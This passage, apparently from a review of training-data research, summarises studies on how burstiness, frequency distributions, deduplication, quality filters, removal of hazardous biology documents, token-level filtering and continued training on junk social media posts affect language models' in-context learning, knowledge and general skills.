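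In some sequences, called bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight. The network could then find the label in the sequence or remember it from earlier training, since each character always had the same label. Two tests separated these strategies. The first used characters the network had never seen, with arbitrary labels, so it could only find the label in the sequence. The second used familiar characters that had not appeared earlier in the sequence, so the network had to remember the label from training.

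A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning but worsened memory, as did more kinds of character. When 90% of sequences were bursty, increasing the number of kinds from 100 to 1,600 made each one rarer and improved in-context learning. Both burstiness and a large number of rare kinds were necessary, but they were not sufficient, because older recurrent networks with the same number of parameters never acquired the skill.

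In these experiments every kind of character was equally common. Chan and colleagues then used 12,800 kinds, including rotated and mirrored versions, and varied the frequency exponent, which is 0 when all kinds are equally common. At 0, the networks learned from the sequence but remembered almost nothing. As the exponent rose, they remembered the ten most common kinds better and became worse at learning from the sequence. At about 1, which is typical of words in natural language, they did both well.

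The networks never memorised the rare kinds at any exponent, but a long tail of these kinds seems to have sustained their in-context learning. Tail narrowing can therefore also harm a general skill, which these networks began to lose at exponents above 1. But Chan and colleagues worked with small networks and images, and they note that the best exponent may depend on the training setup. A language model trained on a huge variety of text might have many more rare items than it needs.

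*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) adds that when the data lacks these properties, the skill sometimes still emerges, but only after much more training.

The skill can also disappear while the data stays the same. In some of Chan and colleagues' runs, networks that had first learned from the sequence came to rely on memory as training went on. In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning can fade with longer training, and Berti and colleagues attribute this to strategies that both compete and cooperate inside the network. Bad data is therefore not necessarily the cause when a skill declines during further training. To tell whether it is, researchers need a comparison model trained for just as long on unchanged data.

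### Filtered and deduplicated web text

Developers routinely thin out their training data by removing duplicates and pages they consider poor. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, compared 23 versions of the same web crawl. They made 14 by filtering out material such as offensive pages, garbled text, near-duplicates and pages with few links pointing to them. A language model rewrote some or all of the text in the other nine, which resemble the rephrased and textbook-style mixtures in Kang and colleagues' earlier study.

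The team trained more than 2,000 models from scratch, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens, and fitted a scaling law for each dataset. The curves often crossed, so a dataset that gave the lowest loss in small models could fall behind in larger ones. A developer who chooses a filter based on small experiments may therefore choose the wrong one for a larger model.

Training on less data often helped. Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text but, according to the fitted curves, cut the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 100. Removing near-duplicates as well saved even more computation. These estimates are somewhat uncertain because they extend the curves well beyond the scale of the training runs.

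Training only on popular pages, judged by their links, was less successful and gave no improvement over training without this filter. Pages too obscure or too new to appear in the table of links gave better results, probably because many of them were recent.

The study's results also test the idea that word frequencies determine how fast a model improves with more data. If skill frequencies followed a power law with the same exponent β as word frequencies, the theory of Michaud and colleagues would give a data exponent of (β − 1)/β. Two of the filtered datasets had a β of about 1.39, which implies a data exponent of 0.28, but their measured exponents were 0.24 and 0.18. Another had a β of 1.06, which implies 0.06, but its measured exponent was 0.19. Across the filtered datasets, the correlation between the two exponents was practically zero (−0.005).

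This means that word frequencies are a poor substitute for skill frequencies, as Cagnetta and colleagues' analysis of artificial languages had already suggested. It doesn't refute the theory, which concerns skill frequencies, and nobody has measured those. Ardalani and colleagues measured only loss, so we can't tell from their results whether any of the filters removed rare skills.

### Removing a whole topic

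Some rare content is dangerous, which gives developers a reason to remove it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to the misuse of biology. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. Unlike the model that lost 30% of C4, the models trained on filtered data got as much training as the one trained on unfiltered data. They repeated a little of the remaining data to reach the same 550 billion tokens.

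The researchers measured the unwanted knowledge with a public multiple-choice benchmark. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on it, but always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, so they also used versions whose answers were harder to guess. In the cloze version, which lists no options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but the difference was less clear. Models may be able to answer some multiple-choice questions with general tricks even when they don't know the subject.

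The researchers saw no clear decline in skills outside biology, which they measured with 53 of the 57 MMLU subjects and with tests of everyday reasoning and passage completion. Ordinary biology is a harder case because it is so close to the deleted material. The researchers treated school and college biology as knowledge worth keeping and tested it separately.

With later training, the filtered models gained the missing knowledge much more slowly than models whose developers had only suppressed it after pretraining, which suggests that the filtered models had never learned it. By contrast, the models studied by Snell and colleagues already had the abilities that brief fine-tuning brought out.

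Adding deliberately false documents about the topic produced no convincing further reduction. This seems to conflict with the arithmetic experiments, where wrong answers did more harm than missing ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their false documents were too inconsistent to give the models coherent false beliefs. By contrast, the wrong answers in the greatest common divisor experiment followed a fixed rule.

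Removing whole documents to filter out one topic also removes everything else in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a harmless test case. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other skills.

O'Brien and colleagues trained only one size of model, but Rathi and Radford covered a hundredfold range of sizes and found that filtering became more effective with scale. Their largest filtered models needed about 7,000 times as much computation as unfiltered models to do equally well on medical text. This can be reconciled with the capacity theory, in which larger models can learn from rarer material and so should get more out of any medical text that the filter missed. A large filtered model may know more medicine than a small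 one and still be further behind an unfiltered model of its own size.

### Isolated facts and widely supported skills

In these experiments, models kept common skills despite large changes to the data, but their knowledge of rare facts depended on the few documents that contained them. When Gu and colleagues replaced 30% of the web text with invented biographies, the average score on five general tests fell by only about 2 percentage points. The model trained without 30% of C4 was also only slightly worse overall. A person's birthplace may appear on a single page, but millions of documents can teach grammar or everyday reasoning, so a model can learn these skills without any particular document.

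O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but not broad tendencies that don't depend on such knowledge. They cite two studies in which removing toxic text from the training data did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to provoke into bad behaviour. Their explanation is still a hypothesis, because nobody has compared filtering out knowledge with filtering out tendencies under the same conditions.

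The number of sources in the training data seems to matter more than whether the model is learning a fact or a procedure. A model can still learn a famous fact when any one page about it is removed. Calculating a slope is a procedure, but it behaved like a fact when one set of worked examples was its main source. In-context learning is a broad skill that depended on having many rare items in the training data, but not on any particular one.

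However, as in the studies of generated text, the general benchmarks mostly test common skills, so they could miss the loss of a skill that appears in few documents.

### Continued training on junk

Most of these experiments compared models trained from scratch, but *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) examines models that already had the skills in question. The researchers continued pretraining existing language models on Twitter/X posts, giving some models junk posts and others control posts. Scores on tests of four cognitive functions fell after training on junk, and the decline persisted after several attempts to repair it.

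The control posts are important because further training on almost any narrow material, even good material, can cause forgetting. Gu and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on a mixture in which 20% of the text was Wikipedia biographies. After 20 billion tokens, its loss on its original kind of text had risen by 0.05, which in their experiments corresponded to a drop of about 2% on general tests. A fall in scores after training on junk social media posts would therefore be weak evidence that the posts' low quality caused it, unless better posts from the same source did less damage.

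The failed repairs make it less likely that the skills were intact and only needed a different prompt. They don't prove that the skills were gone, because a different kind of training might still have brought them back.

The decline also limits how much we can rely on the contrast between isolated facts and widely supported skills. The models had already learned general skills from a great many documents, and continued training on junk deletes none of those documents. They protect a skill while a model is training on them, but not necessarily after training moves on to other data.
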